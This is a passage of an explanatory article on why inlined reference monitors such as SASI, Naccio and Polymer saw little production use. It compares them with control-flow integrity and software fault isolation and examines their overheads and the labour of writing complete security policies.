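# Why inlined reference monitors saw little production adoption

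## What is an inlined reference monitor?

An inlined reference monitor (IRM) is a set of security checks that a tool inserts into a program's code so that the program halts or does something else when it is about to violate a policy. The policy might limit which files the program opens, how much it writes to disk, or whether it may use the network after reading private data. From 1999 onwards, researchers at Cornell, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere built several working IRM systems with general languages for writing policies, but few reached production use. Nobody appears to have surveyed the organisations that did not adopt them, so any explanation has to rest on comparing cases and on accounts from people who maintained related software.

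### The reference monitor

Reference monitors are much older than inlining. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it feared that one of them would write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's solution, which was to check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Later researchers used the term "reference monitor" more generally for a component that intercepts every security-relevant action of a program, such as opening a file or a network connection, and can stop those the policy forbids.

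Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checks can escape them. It must be invoked for every security-relevant action, a property now usually called complete mediation. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day failed these demanding conditions. The hardware of the HIS 635 confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the GCOS III operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor too large to verify, since the operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

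### Moving the checks into the program

A reference monitor usually sits in the operating system's kernel, the privileged core that controls files, memory and devices. When a program needs a file, it makes a system call, the processor switches to the kernel, and the kernel allows or refuses the request. With an inlined monitor, a tool called a rewriter inserts the checks among the program's own instructions.

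Typically, a user or administrator runs the rewriter for protection before running code from a source they do not fully trust. Most rewriters work on compiled code, so this person does not need the source code. Some designs rewrite the program once in advance and keep the result. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper's *A Language-Based Approach to Security* describes a rewriter that acts at load time, when the system brings the program into memory. In their scheme, whoever specifies a monitor supplies the security events it must intercept, the security state (stored information about earlier events), and the security updates, which are code fragments that run at each event and either change the state or block the action.

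An inlined reference monitor sits inside the program it restrains, so it must be protected from that program. Anderson had warned that retrofitting security to an existing system had little chance of success, though he was writing about operating systems. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) describes how two prototypes protected the monitor. The Java prototype relied on the language's type rules, which prevented the application from naming the monitor's variables or jumping past the inserted checks. Its policies still had to forbid indirect ways around the monitor, such as loading new code while the program ran. Intel x86 processors offer no such rules, so the x86 prototype combined every policy with a second one that confined the program's writes and jumps to permitted addresses.

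The policy compiler and rewriter for x86 came to a little over 5,000 lines, although the prototype also depended on properties of the code that the gcc compiler produced. Complete mediation was harder to guarantee. In *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, Vanoverberghe and Piessens call it non-trivial for a rewriter that works on modern object-oriented code.

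### One policy, before and after

Erlingsson and Schneider's standard example is a policy that forbids a program from sending anything over the network after it has read a file. They express it as a two-state security automaton, a state machine that checks a program's actions in order and rejects any sequence that breaks the policy.

| Current state | Next action | New state |
|---|---|---|
| start | file read | hasRead |
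| start | anything else | start |
| hasRead | network send | none: halt the program |
| hasRead | anything else | hasRead |

Take a small program that sends a greeting, or the contents of a file if the user has picked one:

```
text = "hello"
if user picked a file:
    text = file.read()
socket.write(text)
```

After rewriting it looks like this:

```
state = start                    # inserted
text = "hello"
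if user picked a file:
    state = hasRead              # inserted
    text = file.read()
if state is not start: halt      # inserted
socket.write(text)
```

The greeting still goes out. The file does not.

Conceptually, the rewriter produces this by putting a full copy of the automaton before every instruction and then deleting the parts that have no effect there. An instruction that neither reads a file nor sends a message doesn't change the state, so the rewriter deletes the whole copy. A file read leads to hasRead from either state, so the copy reduces to a single assignment. Before a send, the rewriter keeps only the test of the current state.

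The policy is stricter than its purpose requires. A user presumably wants to keep the file's contents on the machine, but this monitor would also halt a program that read a font file and then sent a greeting. Schneider and colleagues explain why no reference monitor can enforce the exact rule. A monitor observes one execution at a time, so it can enforce a policy only if the policy has the form "P(σ) holds for every execution σ of the program", where P is a test on a single execution. Whether information has flowed from a file into a message depends on what the message would have contained in other executions where the file's contents were different.

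Any violation must also be evident after finitely many steps, and nothing the program does later may repair it. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties. Access-control rules are safety properties, but a guarantee that no user is denied a resource forever is not, because a user who has waited for any finite time might still get the resource.

Erlingsson and Schneider's specification of the example matches one Java method for reading, which fetches a single byte, and one for sending. That is fine for an illustration, but a usable policy would also have to cover the other methods in Java's library that do the same things.

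### Rewriting a program with Polymer

Polymer, a later system for Java, made listing methods an explicit first step. A Java compiler turns source code into bytecode, the instructions that a program called the Java virtual machine (JVM) executes. Bytecode keeps the names of methods (named procedures) and of the classes that group them, so a rewriter can find a call by name. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, June 2005) laid out six steps for producing a secured program.

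1. The programmer writes an action declaration file, which lists every method that might affect security. Entries can contain wildcards, so one pattern can cover a whole family of methods. For the policy above, the file would list the methods that read files and those that send data.
2. The rewriter instruments Java's system libraries, inserting calls to the monitor wherever the declaration file requires them. This must happen before the JVM starts, because a running JVM prevents anyone from modifying or reloading many of its libraries. The policy itself need not exist yet.
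3. The programmer writes the policy, and Polymer's policy compiler translates it into ordinary Java and then into bytecode.
4. The user starts the JVM with the modified libraries.
5. The JVM loads the application through a special class loader, the component that brings classes into the JVM. This loader rewrites the application's code in the same way as the libraries.
6. The application runs. Whenever its code or library code is about to invoke a listed method, control passes to a policy manager, which queries the policy and acts on the reply.

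The reply takes one of six forms, which Bauer and colleagues call suggestions. The policy can treat the action as irrelevant, approve it, ask for other code to run first, substitute its own return value, raise an error that the application can catch, or halt the application. The method that produces the suggestion must not change anything. A separate method updates the policy's stored state, but only when the policy manager is about to follow the suggestion. In the file-and-network example, the first method would test whether the program had already read a file, and the second would record the read.

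Bauer and colleagues claim complete mediation for Polymer. This holds for the listed methods, because the monitor intercepts every call to them, even from another part of the policy. It does not check calls to a method that the programmer left out in step 1. A policy update cannot always fix the omission while the program runs, because the libraries have already been rewritten. Bauer and colleagues therefore advise programmers who expect to update their policies to err on the side of listing more methods.

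### From SASI to Polymer

SASI, which Erlingsson and Schneider built at Cornell and described in 1999, came in two versions, one for x86 assembly language and one for Java bytecode. It generalised software fault isolation, an existing technique that rewrites a program to keep its memory accesses and jumps within set regions. The toolmaker builds in that policy, whereas SASI could enforce any policy that a user could write as a security automaton in SAL, a small language of states and transitions. Erlingsson and Schneider did not think either version could become a practical tool. SAL could not store text strings in its state, so it was awkward to write a rule about the same file name appearing twice. The x86 version had a more serious problem, because machine code does not represent functions explicitly and policy authors had to reconstruct application events from sequences of instructions.

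The second Cornell system, PoET/PSLang (Policy Enforcement Toolkit and Policy Specification Language), therefore dropped x86 and kept Java bytecode. It introduced a richer policy language, meant to be easier to use than SAL, for writing the events, state and updates described earlier. *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) used inlined monitors to reproduce Java's own access-control rule, stack inspection, which examines the chain of calls that led to a request. This was a demanding test because it compared the monitors with a mechanism Java already had. The paper presented two versions and found that one performed competitively.

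Naccio came from MIT, also in 1999, and targeted both Java and Windows programs. Evans and Twyman designed it so that policies would not depend on the platform (*Flexible Policy-Directed Code Safety*). A Naccio policy sets rules for abstract resources, such as a file system with an operation "write n bytes to this file". A separate description, the platform interface, states which library methods perform that operation. The sample policy LimitWrite forbids changes to existing files and caps total writing at one million bytes, without naming any Java or Windows methods. The abstract write operation included the number of bytes but not the bytes themselves, so no policy could restrict the content a program wrote unless someone extended the resource description.

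By 2005 the separation of policy from program was well established, and Polymer's main contribution was a way to combine policies. A policy writer creates each policy as a Java class in a slightly extended version of the language, then joins the policies with operators that are themselves policies. The most common operator applies two policies and follows the more restrictive suggestion. If the two policies propose different substitute values for the same call, the operator raises an error. Bauer and colleagues built a policy of about 1,800 lines for email clients this way and tested it on the Pooka client without changing Pooka's source code.

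### The case against relying on the kernel

The researchers' best argument for inlined monitors over enforcement by the operating system's kernel was that an inlined monitor can apply a policy to events inside an application. A kernel can intercept system calls, but many of the operations people care about happen within the program itself. Erlingsson and Schneider cite a web browser that needs to control how helper programs use its resources. Schneider and colleagues point to the Melissa and Love Bug viruses, which arrived as scripts inside email messages. When the user opened the message, the mail program ran the script with all the user's privileges, and the kernel had no opportunity to intervene. A monitor inside the mail program can treat "open a message" and "send a message" as policy events, which the Polymer email policy later did.

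Schneider and colleagues also stressed that a monitor's decision can depend on what the program has done before. An inlined monitor can record application events that never reach the kernel. Otherwise, the use of history is a weaker point for inlining than it looks, because a kernel can keep a record too, and their own theory covers kernel monitors as well as inlined ones.

The third claim was that inlining is faster. A monitor in a separate address space requires a context switch and data copying at each check, and inlined code avoids both. The reasoning is sound, but the SASI experiments did not time a kernel monitor. They compared SASI with MiSFIT, a specialised fault-isolation tool, and with the Security Manager, Java's built-in permission-checking mechanism. Erlingsson and Schneider found no statistical difference in overhead between SASI and the Security Manager. But inlined checks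 can slow a program considerably when a policy requires very many of them. A memory-intensive x86 benchmark took about 3.6 times as long with SASI's checks as without them, compared with 2.4 times as long with MiSFIT's.

Finally, inlining required no changes to the operating system. Twyman (1999), in *Flexible Code Safety for Win32*, notes that Naccio needed no special support from the system or the run-time environment, and that each application could run under its own policy. The rules were also easier to change. Sun had determined where Java called its Security Manager, so adding a call elsewhere required a new release of Java, whereas a SASI user could add a check by editing the automaton.

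## How far did inlined monitors get in production?

SASI, PoET/PSLang, Naccio and Polymer left almost no trace of use outside research. There seems to be no public record that any company deployed or sold one of them, or that anyone maintained a release after the research ended. Some organisation may have run one privately, but what survives is mostly demonstrations, papers and project pages, which suggests that people tried the software out rather than relied on it.

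### What became of the four systems

SASI got as far as two web demonstrations, one for each prototype, and Erlingsson and Schneider were already building a replacement when they published. The x86 version was also less safe than it seemed. It relied on code from the gcc compiler always keeping its stack pointer, the register that marks the end of a program's working memory, within the program's own data. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, later printed a short C function that violates this condition. The function allocates unused buffers until the stack pointer is close to an address of the attacker's choice, then calls a second function, whose arguments overwrite whatever is there.

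Little is known about the later history of the replacement, PoET/PSLang. Erlingsson was affiliated with deCODE Genetics, a company in Reykjavik, when he and Schneider published their work on stack inspection in 2000. It is not publicly known whether his move slowed the project.

Naccio has the fullest record. The project's home page, *Policy-Directed Code Safety* (Evans, 2000), lists papers, theses and talks. Evans last updated it on 1 October 2000, about 17 months after he and Twyman presented the system. His change log records work on the policy library and the policy compiler in April 1999, followed by theses and slides. People in industry had heard of Naccio. Evans gave versions of his talk at AT&T, Compaq, IBM, Lucent and Microsoft, and he links to a March 2000 piece on code safety by a columnist for the trade publication eWeek. In the abstract of his talk, Evans claimed that Naccio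 solved the problems of earlier systems "without sacrificing performance or convenience".

The public could also try Naccio through Evans's *Naccio Challenge*, a web form on which visitors chose a policy and tried to defeat it. One policy, called Paranoid, banned the network and the display, and let a program create up to three new files in one temporary directory. Evans later disabled the form "due to security concerns" and invited people to email him for a local copy, which was far from a supported product. He doesn't say whether the concern was with Naccio's checks or with the web server, so the shutdown shouldn't be counted as a failure of the monitor.

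Polymer was at least available to outsiders. DePaul University's course notes, *Security Automata*, directed students to its Princeton project page. The best evidence that Polymer worked on a real application is Bauer and colleagues' test on the Pooka email client. Part of their policy sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to a demonstration address at Princeton, which no ordinary user would want.

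Ten years after SASI, Jones and Hamlen (2009), in *Enforcing IRM Security Policies*, still called inlined monitors "an emerging paradigm". They were building such monitors and had no obvious reason to play down the monitors' success. Inlined checks eventually reached production in Java in the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which used their own implementations rather than any of these four systems.

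Some of the same researchers had more success with a different kind of inlined check, control-flow integrity, which is now part of several compilers and operating systems. In 2005 Erlingsson, who had worked on SASI and PoET, and Ligatti, who had worked on Polymer, published a scheme for it with Martín Abadi and Mihai Budiu. *Control-flow integrity*, a practitioner's history on isopenbsdsecu.re, calls their scheme the first practical one.

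### Control-flow integrity

Programs written in C and C++ often call a function through an address stored in memory. An attacker who exploits a bug to overwrite that address can make the program jump to code of the attacker's choosing. Control-flow integrity (CFI) adds a check just before the call. The compiler works out which functions the call could legitimately reach, usually by matching the types of their arguments and results, and inserts code that compares the stored address with this set:

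```
target = record.function
if target not in valid_targets: crash    # inserted
call target
```

A related check protects returns. When a function finishes, the processor goes back to an address saved in memory, and an attacker can overwrite this address too. The compiler adds code that saves a second copy of the address on a separate "shadow stack". Before the function returns, the program either uses this copy or compares it with the original.

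CFI took nearly ten years to get from a research paper to a mainstream compiler. Houy and Bartel (2024), in *Twenty years later*, date its first integration into GCC and LLVM, two widely used compiler projects, to 2014. Microsoft added its own version, Control Flow Guard, to Windows in 2015. For Android, Houy and Bartel give 2018 for both the kernel and parts of its other software, whereas isopenbsdsecu.re gives 2017 for the first applications and 2019 for the kernel. Control Flow Guard was still vulnerable after it shipped, and according to the same site Microsoft removed it in 2018 from its bug bounty, the scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

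Adoption is still uneven. Houy and Bartel built a tool that looks for the inserted code in compiled programs, and found it in about 29% of the binaries in Android 13 but in under 1% of those in the Linux distributions Ubuntu and Debian. The share had risen with successive versions of Android but not of the Linux distributions. These figures may be too low. In Houy and Bartel's own evaluation, the tool missed up to 17% of protected binaries, and *Paper Notes* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, objects that it recognises only the code that the Clang compiler produces for 64-bit Arm processors. If that is right, the Linux figure is weak evidence about programs built with other compilers or for other processors.

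Even so, switching CFI on is harder than it sounds. Becker, Hollick and Classen, in *SoK*, point out that developers can apply it to existing code by setting compiler flags, which takes less effort than rewriting the code in a safer language. But Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity*, say developers have no guidance on applying CFI to real software. The checks can also break working programs, a problem that Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues (2019) evaluated in *CONFIRM*. In December 2025, researchers were still working on tools to automate applying CFI to older C and C++ code, among them *CFIghter* (2025).

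### Software fault isolation

With software fault isolation (SFI), the technique that SASI generalised, untrusted code can share an address space with other code without overwriting its data. Shmatikov, in *Inline Reference Monitors*, a university lecture, gives a small example. Suppose that a module may write only to addresses from 0x1200 to 0x12FF, where 0x marks a number in base 16. Before each write, the inserted code clears the upper half of the address and sets it to 12:

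```
tmp = address AND 0x00FF    # inserted
tmp = tmp OR 0x1200         # inserted
write to tmp
```

If the module tries to write to 0x3456, the write goes to 0x1256 instead. The program gets no error message, but a stray write can damage only the module's own data. McCamant and Morrisett defend this choice as faster, since forcing an address into range avoids a branch, and say legitimate code should rarely produce a bad address anyway. In their earlier experiments, stopping to report violations added an average of 12% to the overhead.

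It is harder to prevent the code from jumping past the inserted instructions straight to the write. The original 1993 design, by Wahbe and colleagues, reserved a processor register that always held a permitted address, so a jump directly to the write did no harm. On x86, instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can also make the processor read a different instruction. McCamant and Morrisett's prototype, PittSFIeld, prevented this by dividing the code into 16-byte chunks, allowing computed jumps only to the start of a chunk, and keeping each check in the same chunk as the operation it guards.

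Google's Native Client brought a version of this scheme to the Chrome browser. In an early FAQ, Google described it as an "open-source research technology" for running x86 code in web applications. Native Client divided code into 32-byte blocks, and a mask before each computed jump cleared the last five bits of the target so the jump could land only at the start of a block. It also banned instructions that would let a module call the operating system directly. Chrome could check a module for these properties before running it, so the user did not have to trust whoever compiled it. By the time Native Client was a Chrome product, Google was advertising that modules ran "nearly as fast as native compiled code".

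Google has since retired Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for the web. Its designers released a first version in 2017, according to a talk published by Profian, a software company. The browser translates a WebAssembly module into machine code and confines the module's memory accesses to one block. It can insert a bounds check before each access, or reserve enough address space around the block to cover every address the module can form. When the module calls a function through a stored reference, the browser checks that the target has the expected type, much as in CFI. This form of SFI has seen more production use than the other techniques covered here. All the major browsers now run WebAssembly, and some companies also use it to isolate customers' code on servers.

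### Fixed and site-written policies

Zeng, Tan and Erlingsson (2013), in *Strato*, call CFI and SFI "low-level" inlined reference monitors, and Erlingsson had helped to develop the general kind. CFI and SFI differ from SASI and Polymer in who has to write the policy.

CFI and SFI each enforce a fixed policy, a single rule that the toolmaker builds in. The data the rule needs may vary by program, but the compiler works it out, for example by finding the valid targets of each call. SASI, PoET/PSLang, Naccio and Polymer were designed for site-written policies, which the developer, administrator or user must write for each case. Policy writers could reuse parts from a library, as the Naccio and Polymer projects encouraged, but someone still had to decide which files a program needed and which of its connections were legitimate. A developer can protect an email client with CFI by setting a compiler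 flag and dealing with whatever breaks, whereas Bauer and colleagues wrote about 1,800 lines to protect one with Polymer.

The extra work provided protection that fixed policies cannot. Shmatikov notes that CFI does not stop an attack that follows the program's normal paths but passes a wrong argument to a system call or substitutes one file name for another. A program with CFI can still read a private file and send it over the network if it does so through its ordinary code. SFI alone does not prevent this either. Native Client restricted network access by making modules go through the browser's JavaScript, where the browser's existing rules applied. Google chose that arrangement once for every web application.

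This contrast suggests that inlining itself may not have been the barrier. Microsoft and Google put CFI and SFI checks into software that enormous numbers of people use, mostly without knowing the checks are there. If vendors had been unwilling in principle to ship programs with security checks spliced into their code, CFI and SFI should have failed as well.

The comparison is weaker evidence that policy writing stopped the others, because the two groups differ in several ways. CFI defends against memory corruption attacks, a severe and continuing problem in C and C++ that Java's type rules largely prevent. Its promoters also controlled compilers, operating systems and browsers, so they could turn on a check for everyone downstream, while a university group with a Java rewriter had to persuade each site separately.

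A fixed policy spares each site the labour of writing its own, and it is also easier to verify. PittSFIeld's safety depends on a separate checker of roughly a thousand lines, and McCamant and Morrisett produced a machine-checked proof that any program the checker approves obeys the memory rule. They needed only one proof, because the rule never changes. For a site-written policy, proving that the rewriter inserts checks correctly would not show that the policy itself is right, so someone would have to examine the policy at every site. The ease of verifying a fixed policy comes close to Anderson's third requirement, that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

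Fixed policies also took a long time to succeed. About 16 years passed between the 1993 SFI paper and the published account of Native Client in 2009. In 2000, when Evans stopped updating Naccio's page, an observer could reasonably have said that SFI had failed to gain adoption too.

### Were inlined monitors too slow?

A simpler explanation is that the general monitors added too much run-time overhead. Their builders published measurements, but used different machines and tests, so the rows below are not a ranking.

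| System and source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SASI for x86, Erlingsson and Schneider | Running time with memory and jump checks | 36% longer on a message-digest program, 65% on a simulated disk, 264% on a memory-intensive program |
| Polymer, Bauer and colleagues | Rewriting all 28,742 methods in Java's standard libraries | 107 seconds, once |
| Polymer, Bauer and colleagues | Loading an application class | 12 ms, twice the normal time |
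| Polymer, Bauer and colleagues | Passing control to the policy and back | 0.62 ms per monitored call |
| PittSFIeld (SFI), McCamant and Morrisett | Standard processor benchmarks | 21% average overhead |
| Strato (CFI with SFI for reads and writes), Zeng and colleagues | Standard processor benchmarks | 19.9% overhead on 32-bit x86, 25.3% on 64-bit |

Bauer and colleagues describe Polymer's overhead of 0.62 ms per monitored call as very low, and for an email client it probably was. A thousand monitored calls would add 0.62 seconds, spread over a session that the program spends mostly waiting for the user. They found the overhead "rarely noticeable" with the email client Pooka, although they could not measure it precisely because so much depended on what the user did.

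The same 0.62 ms would cripple other programs. On the 2.2 GHz test machine, it is about 1.4 million processor cycles, a lot for passing control to a policy and back. If a program read a file one byte at a time through the single-byte method in the earlier SASI example, a policy that monitored that method would add more than ten minutes to reading a million bytes, not counting the policy's own work. A busy server would run into trouble with far fewer calls, since about 1,600 monitored calls a second would use up all of one processor's time.

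Polymer as published was too slow for some uses. Bauer and colleagues say that they had not concentrated on efficiency and that much could be improved. But one PoET version of stack inspection and SASI's version of the Security Manager had run about as fast as Java's own checks, so a general policy language did not have to be slow. Inlining could even save time, because SASI's rewriter could leave out checks that were certain to pass, while Sun's Security Manager ran at every fixed checkpoint. Using benchmarks from the Naccio project, Erlingsson and Schneider estimated that realistic applications might run up to four times as fast when the checks were unnecessary.

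These results call for some caution because the people who built the monitors also chose the tests, and SASI's comparison with the Security Manager used microbenchmarks, which time small operations in isolation. A team running a large Java server could reasonably have wanted better evidence. But Sun already shipped the Security Manager with Java, and customers who turned it on accepted the slowdown from its checks, so a similar slowdown would hardly have ruled out an inlined monitor.

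The history of the fixed-policy systems is also evidence that speed, though important, doesn't fully explain why inlined monitors saw little production use. Houy and Bartel say that most early CFI implementations had too much overhead to be usable. LLVM's developers withdrew the shadow stack for 64-bit x86 because another thread could change a return address between the check and the return, and closing that gap would have slowed returns unacceptably. PittSFIeld left memory reads unchecked by default because checking them had often more than doubled the overhead in another group's earlier experiments. In each case engineers cut or reshaped the check until its overhead was tolerable, then shipped a version of it. The 20% overheads in the table come from research prototypes and would have been a poor guide to whether CFI and SFI would reach production.

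Nobody seems to have put comparable effort into speeding up Polymer, or into packaging PoET's stack inspection monitor, which already ran about as fast as Java's. Switching from Java's version to PoET's would have let a site change the rules, but there is no sign that any site switched.

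## How much work is a complete policy for a large API?

Whoever writes a policy for an inlined monitor has to know the application programming interface (API), the set of methods through which a program uses files, the network and other resources. They must list the methods the monitor has to intercept and decide which of the intercepted calls to allow, since a rewriter automates neither task.

### Missing a method, or catching too many

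Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2004), in *A Language and System for Composing Security Policies*, count a dozen or so methods in Java's standard libraries that open a file. Some create ordinary file streams, others create temporary files or open zip archives, and a program can also run an operating-system command that opens a file for it. A policy that covers only file streams lets a program open files in these other ways.

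Some of Bauer and colleagues' introductory examples have such gaps. LimitFilesOpen is meant to cap the number of files a program has open at once, but it counts only files opened through certain stream constructors (methods that create an object). Zip archives that a program opens don't count toward the cap. OnlyLocalHosts is meant to stop connections to outside machines, but it intercepts only the constructors that take the host's name as text, not the ones that take its address as an object. These are teaching examples, and Bauer and colleagues point out the file problem and offer a remedy. Still, the people who built Polymer wrote them, and an ordinary administrator would probably do worse.

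Wildcards shorten the list but can match too much or too little. A pattern that matches every constructor in the package java.io covers the file streams, but it also covers classes that only read text from memory, so a policy that halted the program on every match would break harmless code. The same pattern would still miss the zip archive classes, which are in a different package.

Polymer lets a method run unchecked if the policy doesn't list it, so an omission leaves a security gap that may go unnoticed for years. A stricter design would block every call the policy didn't mention, so an omission would break the program. Users would notice quickly, and some would switch the monitor off.

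Bauer and colleagues' rewriter instrumented all 28,742 methods in Java's standard libraries, spread over 3,948 classes, in under two minutes. But monitoring every method would make a busy program unusably slow, because each monitored call adds a delay. Someone therefore has to choose the methods that matter, and nothing in the bytecode marks them. A few methods cannot be monitored at all. Bauer and colleagues found that Sun's Java virtual machine would not start if they had modified the constructor of Object, the class from which all others descend, and that it resisted changes to Class.newInstance, which creates objects of a class chosen while the program runs.

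Polymer shortens the list by putting the check inside the body of the listed method, where it also catches calls that arrive through other library methods. If ten methods open files by calling an eleventh, the policy writer needs to list only the eleventh. But the writer has to read the library's source code to find out which methods call which, and a call to a low-level method reveals less about the program's purpose. For example, a call that opens a network connection doesn't show whether the program is fetching mail or loading a picture.

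A policy can intercept every relevant method and still make the wrong decision. LimitFilesOpen intercepts the right methods for closing file streams and subtracts one from its count each time the program calls them. But it doesn't account for the fact that Java allows a program to close the same stream repeatedly without an error. A hostile program could close one file a hundred times, drive the count below zero and then open far more files than the cap allows.

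### The email policy

The largest worked example is the 1,800-line email policy that Bauer and colleagues wrote for clients that use JavaMail, a Java library for sending and receiving mail. They tested it on Pooka, a client with about 50,000 lines of code.

The policy has a general part and an email-specific part. The general part, which the group included in all its high-level policies, stops a program from misusing operating-system commands, class loading and reflection (the ability to call methods whose names the program chooses as it runs). It also warns the user when memory has almost run out.

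In the email part, the policy first checks whether the client carries a cryptographic signature. A signed client may do as it likes, although the policy logs its security-relevant actions. For an unsigned client, the policy

- asks the user to confirm any web connection, permits standard mail connections, and refuses all others;
- asks the user to confirm the recipients of each outgoing message;
- logs incoming and outgoing mail;
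- prevents the client from creating executable files, and warns the user on opening a message with an attachment.

The policy also has features that have little to do with security, such as adding contact details to outgoing messages and shortening long subject lines, so a safe email client would need fewer than 1,800 lines of policy. The line count is also a poor guide to what the work would have cost a company, because it doesn't measure hours. The policy should in principle work with other JavaMail clients, so a company could have spread that cost across them.

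Many of the lines reflect judgements that an automated tool could not have made. For example, ten methods fetch mail, seven for the IMAP mail protocol and three for POP3. One of them, "expunge", permanently removes messages that the user has marked for deletion, but it counts as fetching mail because it also returns those messages to the program. A policy author looking for methods that fetch mail could easily miss it.

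Other judgements made the policy simpler but less protective. A later version recognised mail connections by their port, the number that identifies a service on a remote machine, so a hostile client could send private files to any attacker's machine that listened on a mail port. Checking that the traffic followed a mail protocol would have taken a lot of engineering and slowed the client down. The same version recognised dangerous attachments by four filename endings, .exe, .vbs, .hta and .mdb, though Windows also runs files that end in .bat or .scr.

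The case study is good evidence that experts could write a substantial policy in Polymer and that a real application kept working under it. It is weaker evidence that the policy was complete, because testing on one client exercises only the routes that client uses. It also does not show how well an administrator who had not built Polymer would have done at writing such a policy.

### The odds of a complete list

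Care alone is unlikely to produce a complete list of methods. If a policy must name 200 methods and its author catches each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the author will miss two on average. The chance of missing none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of a complete list, the author would have to miss only about one method in 1,900.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that omissions are independent. Real omissions tend to cluster. An author who doesn't know that Java's zip library opens files will miss all its constructors, while one who does know can catch them with a single wildcard. Some methods are also much easier to overlook than others. The table keeps the expected number of omissions at two and changes only how they arise.

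| How the author makes mistakes | Expected omissions | Chance of a complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Catches each of 200 methods with probability 0.99, independently | 2 | 13% |
| Always catches 196 obvious methods, and catches each of 4 obscure ones with probability 0.5, independently | 2 | 6% |
| Catches or misses methods in 20 families of ten, each whole family with probability 0.99, independently | 2 | 82% |

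Clustering makes a complete list much more likely, but when the author does make a mistake, at least ten methods go unguarded at once. The calculation therefore shows only that an author can be right about 99% of the methods and still probably leave some unguarded, and the 13% is not a forecast for any real policy.

Assuming that reviewers make independent mistakes also overstates the value of review. If a second person independently caught 99% of whatever the first had missed, the chance of a complete list would rise to 98%. But two Java programmers who learned from the same documentation are likely to overlook the same obscure methods. An attacker needs to find only one useful omission, whatever the average number of omissions is.

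### Moving the list into a shared library

The researchers knew that listing methods was laborious, and both Naccio and Polymer had a way to do it once for many policies. In Naccio, the list goes in the platform interface. Polymer groups methods into abstract actions. For example, a policy can refer to FileOpen, and a separate definition lists the dozen or so methods that count as opening a file.

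This saves work because one expert can write the list for a platform, every policy can use it, and correcting the list fixes all of them. Twyman expected that most users would just choose among standard policies and that administrators would combine ready-made rules, without either group needing to look inside the platform interface.

His own Windows prototype shows how much work was left for the expert. Its platform interface covered only calls that affect the file system, and many large applications would not run properly under it because they used other resources or used the API in unsupported ways. Windows has two versions of many functions, one for ASCII file names and one for Unicode file names. The prototype did not support Unicode text, so it handled the ASCII version of the delete function and banned the Unicode version. A program that used the Unicode version would have triggered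 a violation even under a policy that allowed deleting files.

Each function also needs a careful description. A Windows program that tries to delete a missing file gets an informative error, so it can use the delete function to find out whether a file exists. Twyman's interface therefore treats a delete call as two abstract operations, deleting a file and observing whether it exists. He named such error behaviour as a key difficulty in writing an accurate interface. He thought a complete interface would take "significant time and effort" but pose no serious design problem. Someone would have to repeat the work for each new set of system calls. He suggested that tools might generate interfaces for supplementary libraries automatically, but left this to future research.

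An error in a shared list, like a correction, affects every policy that uses the list. Polymer's FileOpen groups methods that take different arguments, but it has to report the file's name in a consistent form. In the sample definition that Bauer and colleagues printed, opening a zip archive yields the path as the program supplied it, such as /tmp/a.zip. Creating a new file yields only the last part of the path, such as a.txt, because that is what Java's getName method returns. A policy meant to confine a program to the /tmp directory would need the rest of the new file's path. The sample is abbreviated, and the mistake is easy to fix.

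The policy author still has to write a list, though a shorter one. Naccio's rule against overwriting files has to include each abstract operation that can alter an existing file, including opening it for writing, appending to it, deleting it and changing its modification time.

Abstract actions and platform interfaces thus shift the work from every site to whoever maintains the shared library. This is worthwhile if someone does maintain it, but there is no sign that anyone took over Naccio's platform interfaces after Evans stopped updating the project's page.

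### Reusing whole policies

Polymer let authors build large policies from a library of small ones. This helps most with rules that nearly every program needs, like those in the general part of the email policy. Application-specific rules are harder to reuse, and even well-written small policies can interact badly when combined.

Suppose one library policy allows only web connections and another allows only mail connections. Joining them with Polymer's most common operator, which follows the stricter reply, would block every connection, because each policy forbids what the other permits. Bauer and colleagues used a different operator, TryWith, which consults the second policy only if the first rejects the connection. The combined policy allows only web and mail connections.

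A third operator, Dominates, applies the first policy to any action relevant to that policy and the second policy to all other actions. The email policy uses it to join the network rules to the rule against creating executable files, which works because the two sets of rules cover different actions. If someone later extended the first set to cover file creation, Polymer would stop applying the second set to those actions, without warning. Whoever assembles a policy from reusable parts therefore has to know which actions each part covers, which is some of the knowledge that reuse was supposed to make unnecessary.

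### Learning a policy from a program's behaviour

Another approach is to run a program normally, record what it does, and permit only that from then on. Some Linux security tools, including AppArmor, can draft policies from such records. Polymer had most of the parts needed to do this. Its Audit policy logged a program's actions and could be wrapped around Trivial, a policy that allowed everything.

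Recording a program's calls helps a policy author decide what to allow, but it helps much less with listing what to intercept. Polymer logs only calls to methods the author has already listed, so a forgotten method won't appear in the log. The author could list every method while recording, but the program would run very slowly, and the author would then have to work out which calls mattered among thousands of harmless ones.

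A policy learned from recorded sessions can miss rare behaviour, however good the recording is. Suppose a mail client repairs a damaged mailbox in one session out of a thousand, using a method that nothing else in the client uses. After 500 recorded sessions, there is about a 61% chance that the repair has never occurred, in which case the learned policy would block it when the user needed it. A 95% chance of seeing the repair at least once would require about 3,000 sessions. Writing tests for unusual cases would work better than waiting for them to occur, but someone has to think of the cases.

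Recording is also a problem for inlined monitors in particular, because researchers often presented them as protection against code from untrusted sources. The resulting policy will permit any misbehaviour that occurs during the recording. If the program misbehaves only afterwards, the policy may catch it, but only when the harmful action differs from anything the program did before. For example, a mail client that steals messages by sending them might look normal.

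### Site-written policies on the web

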